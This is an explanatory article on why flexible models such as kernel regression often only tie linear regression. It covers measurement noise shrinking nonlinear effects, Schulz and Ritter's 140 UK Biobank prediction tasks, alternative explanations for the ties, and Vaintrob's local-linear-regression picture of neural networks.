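The quadratic pattern shrinks more than the linear one. In general, the Hermite polynomial of degree k is multiplied by ρ^(k/2), so a fraction ρᵏ of its variance survives. An interaction between k different inputs shrinks in the same way, and if the inputs have different reliabilities, the surviving fraction is the product of those reliabilities. The surviving variance of all the nonlinear parts adds up to the exact advantage of the best possible predictor over the best linear one. The underlying results are decades old. Schulz and Ritter combined them and verified the combined result in the proof checker Lean.

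| Share of variance that survives | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effect | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Two-way interaction | 81% | 49% | 25% | 9% |
| Three-way interaction | 73% | 34% | 12% | 3% |

For the target erf(β·x) with clean inputs, the best predictor beats the best linear one by 0.040, the linear error floor. If every input carries independent noise as large as its signal, so that the reliability is 0.5, the lowest error is 0.252 for a linear function and 0.248 for any function. The advantage shrinks to a tenth of its size because the nonlinear part of the erf curve starts at degree three. More examples cannot restore it, since 0.248 is the error with unlimited data.

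When features have a reliability of 0.5, averaging four repeated measurements of each one cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.8, so 64 per cent of a two-way interaction's variance remains instead of 25 per cent.

Noise weakens a curved relationship but does not make it linear. For the target z² and a reliability of 0.5, noise reduces the variance that a model can explain from 2 to 0.5, and a linear model still explains none of it. Lin and colleagues make the same point about targets with only a quadratic part. Noise can therefore make linear and flexible models tie at a useful level of accuracy only if the target has a linear part.

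### 140 prediction tasks from UK Biobank

Schulz and Ritter tested the idea on UK Biobank, a large British health study. They built 140 tasks, each predicting one outcome, such as age, blood pressure or depression, from one of six kinds of measurement (body composition, blood tests and four kinds of MRI data). For each task they trained ridge regression and kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel on 10,000 participants, tuned both on separate data, and repeated the comparison on ten random splits.

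The tasks had between 20 and 96 inputs, so there were at least 100 examples per input. At that ratio, by the exact formula for least squares, a linear fit's error is within about 1 per cent of the lowest any linear model can reach. A kernel method that beat ridge regression here would almost certainly have learned something nonlinear.

The flexible model measurably outperformed the linear one in 20 of the 140 tasks. In 30 tasks, neither model beat a trivial prediction such as the average, so there was no learnable signal. In the remaining 90 or so, both models predicted the outcome about equally well. A gap counted only if it was at least 5 per cent of the available signal and at least two standard errors wide, so the flexible model may have had a small advantage in some of the ties. All 20 gaps came from the roughly 70 tasks with a numerical outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, Schulz and Ritter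 scored accuracy, which changes only when a prediction crosses the boundary between yes and no, so it can miss improvements that squared error would detect.

They then added artificial noise to the inputs of the 20 tasks and retuned both models. When the added noise was as large as the variation already in the inputs, the gap between their scores had shrunk by a larger percentage than the linear model's score in 19 of the 20 tasks. The exception was predicting blood pressure from diffusion MRI, where the gap was only 0.007 of the outcome's variance before any noise was added.

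An experiment with synthetic data instead reduced the measurement noise. At a reliability of 0.2, a kernel method and ridge regression performed almost equally well on a curved target. Averaging up to 16 repeated measurements, which raised the reliability to as much as 0.8, restored the kernel method's advantage.

### Three causes of a tie

Noise is one reason a flexible model might not outperform a linear one. Schulz and Ritter name two others, and each requires a different remedy.

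| Cause of the tie | What would let the flexible model pull ahead | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise hides the nonlinear part | Better or repeated measurements | Connections between brain regions in resting-state MRI |
| There are too few examples | More participants | Interactions among millions of genetic variants |
| The features are already linear in the outcome | Different features, if the old ones discarded information | Kidney function estimated from creatinine, age and sex |

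In the kidney example, a doctor's nonlinear formula combines the three raw measurements, so a linear model that takes the result as an input benefits from the formula's nonlinearity. A fourth possibility is that the biology itself is linear. Fitting both models to the raw measurements would help to distinguish these two cases, since the flexible model could then beat the linear one only if the outcome depended nonlinearly on those measurements.

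Laboratories can read genetic variants almost without error, so measurement noise cannot explain why linear genetic scores do as well as deep networks. Blood protein data seem to meet the conditions for a flexible model, since the measurements are fairly reliable and one study had about 50,000 participants. Neural networks in that study beat a linear method for 11 of 27 diseases. But the linear method assumed that few proteins matter, so part of the gain may come from the choice of baseline. Schulz and Ritter suggest checking against ridge regression.

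When the noise has a large standard deviation σ, the advantage from two-way interactions shrinks in proportion to 1/σ⁴, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as σ⁴. Doubling σ therefore requires about 16 times as many examples. Schulz and Ritter offer this as a rule of thumb because the argument combines the exact gap for one target with a worst-case estimate of how hard targets are to learn.

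### What the biobank results leave open

The 19 of 20 result confirms that noise easily removes nonlinear advantages, but it does not explain the 90 ties. The noise experiment used only tasks where the flexible model had already won, so existing noise had not hidden the nonlinear part in those tasks. The experiment also provides little information about the noise already in the data. By the formula, doubling the variance of the inputs with added noise leaves a quarter of a two-way interaction's advantage, whether the original reliability was 0.95 or 0.4. Schulz and Ritter acknowledge that showing that existing noise caused the ties would require reducing it through repeated measurements in the same session, which UK Biobank does not provide.

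Too little data is a serious alternative explanation for the ties between linear and flexible models. Schulz and Ritter argue that ties persist even in large cohorts with few features. But in one of their simulations, with 10,000 examples and 20 or more inputs, the flexible model did not beat ridge regression on interactions, even without noise. Every biobank task had at least 20 inputs and 10,000 training participants. The 96 diffusion MRI inputs have 4,656 squares and pairwise products, which leaves about two training participants for each. Real inputs are correlated, which makes the problem easier than this count suggests, and some tasks with 20 and 45 inputs did show a gap. Rerunning the tied tasks with more participants would help test this explanation.

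Comparing kinds of measurement does not settle the question either. The size of the gap was almost uncorrelated with published reliability (−0.02). Schulz and Ritter reply that some outcomes have far more nonlinear structure than others, which hides the effect of reliability. This is plausible, but if so, the comparison could hardly have produced evidence against their theory. Resting-state MRI has the lowest published reliability, 0.2 to 0.3, and showed no gap in any task, as the theory would suggest. However, that figure describes individual connections between brain regions. The models used 50 combinations of 1,485 connections, and nobody estimated the reliability of those combinations.

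The reliability that matters is also hard to measure, because it includes only variation relevant to the outcome. Stable anatomical differences unrelated to a disease act as noise when predicting it, so repeat scans give only an upper limit on this reliability. The theory is therefore more general but harder to refute, since even a perfectly repeatable measurement can have low reliability for a particular outcome.

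The exact formula assumes Gaussian inputs with additive Gaussian noise that is independent of the outcome, and either uncorrelated inputs or equal noise on all of them. In the biobank data, the gap shrank more slowly than the formula allows, with a median fitted exponent of 1.7 when the theory requires at least 2. Schulz and Ritter attribute this to departures from the idealised model and rely only on the direction of the effect. For classification, they have only an upper bound on the advantage. Noise in the outcome, by contrast, raises every model's error equally and does not change the gap.

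Sedki, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) report in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* that noise generally flattened and straightened curves in earlier simulations, by an amount that depended on the noise, the sample size, the shape of the curve and the distribution of the inputs. Their own simulations show that the hidden curvature can sometimes be recovered without measuring everyone again. They tested five dose-response shapes at reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.5, and gave each method repeat measurements for only 250 or 750 people.

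The most accurate method overall adds extra noise in steps, tracks how the fitted curve changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This estimates the true curve, which answers a question about the biology. It does not improve predictions for a new patient whose measurement is just as noisy, so the limit that Schulz and Ritter derive still applies to prediction.

Lin and colleagues give another reason linear models can do well when applied to a new hospital or period. Suppose the linear part of the target stays the same, but the nonlinear part shrinks to a fraction a of what it was in training. A flexible model that keeps the old nonlinear part then has an extra error proportional to (1 − a)², while a linear model that ignores it has one proportional to a². The linear model therefore has the smaller error if a is below one half.

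This cannot explain the biobank ties, because those tests used random splits of one study, which would not reveal the problem. Linear relationships can also change between places, and using a linear model gives no protection when they do.

### Many local linear regressions

In a short forum post, *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, Dmitry Vaintrob observes that linear models do surprisingly well at reproducing double descent and the way error scales with data, at least for fairly shallow networks on tasks such as MNIST. He offers an explanation for this, but calls it a "hot take" and is not confident that it is correct.

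He assumes that a network breaks its input into many features, each in its own low-dimensional linear subspace, and processes them separately or in small groups. He also assumes that the data vary fairly smoothly within each subspace, that the function to learn is roughly linear over small regions, and that a weight update mostly affects a small cluster of similar examples, such as those where a language model completes "Barack" with "Obama". If all four assumptions hold, each update solves a small linear regression on nearby points.

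Vaintrob's argument depends on the low-dimensional subspaces, because random points in many dimensions are all far from each other, and a small region around one example would contain no others. This is true of the isotropic Gaussian inputs in the earlier theorems, so the argument cannot explain why kernels reduce to ridge regression there.

Even if the picture is right, a network may still do better than linear regression on the whole input. For example, the target |z| consists of two straight lines, so two local linear functions fit it perfectly, while a single one has an error of at least 0.363. Vaintrob expects a collection of different linear regressions, at different levels of detail, to model a network better than a single one. The four-unit network that learned the exclusive-or clusters, with one unit for each cluster, behaved much like this. A reply to the post raises the related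 difficulty that mixtures of Gaussians fall outside the family of distributions that linear regression describes.

The ResNet experiments of Wei and colleagues support part of the analogy. When they replaced a network with its tangent kernel, random-matrix theory predicted the kernel's error and how that error falls with more data. But the fine-tuned networks made fewer mistakes than the tangent kernel on all four datasets in the comparison. Vaintrob's post contains no measurements. He writes that he would become more confident if someone found linear-regression behaviour of this local kind in a real learning problem.
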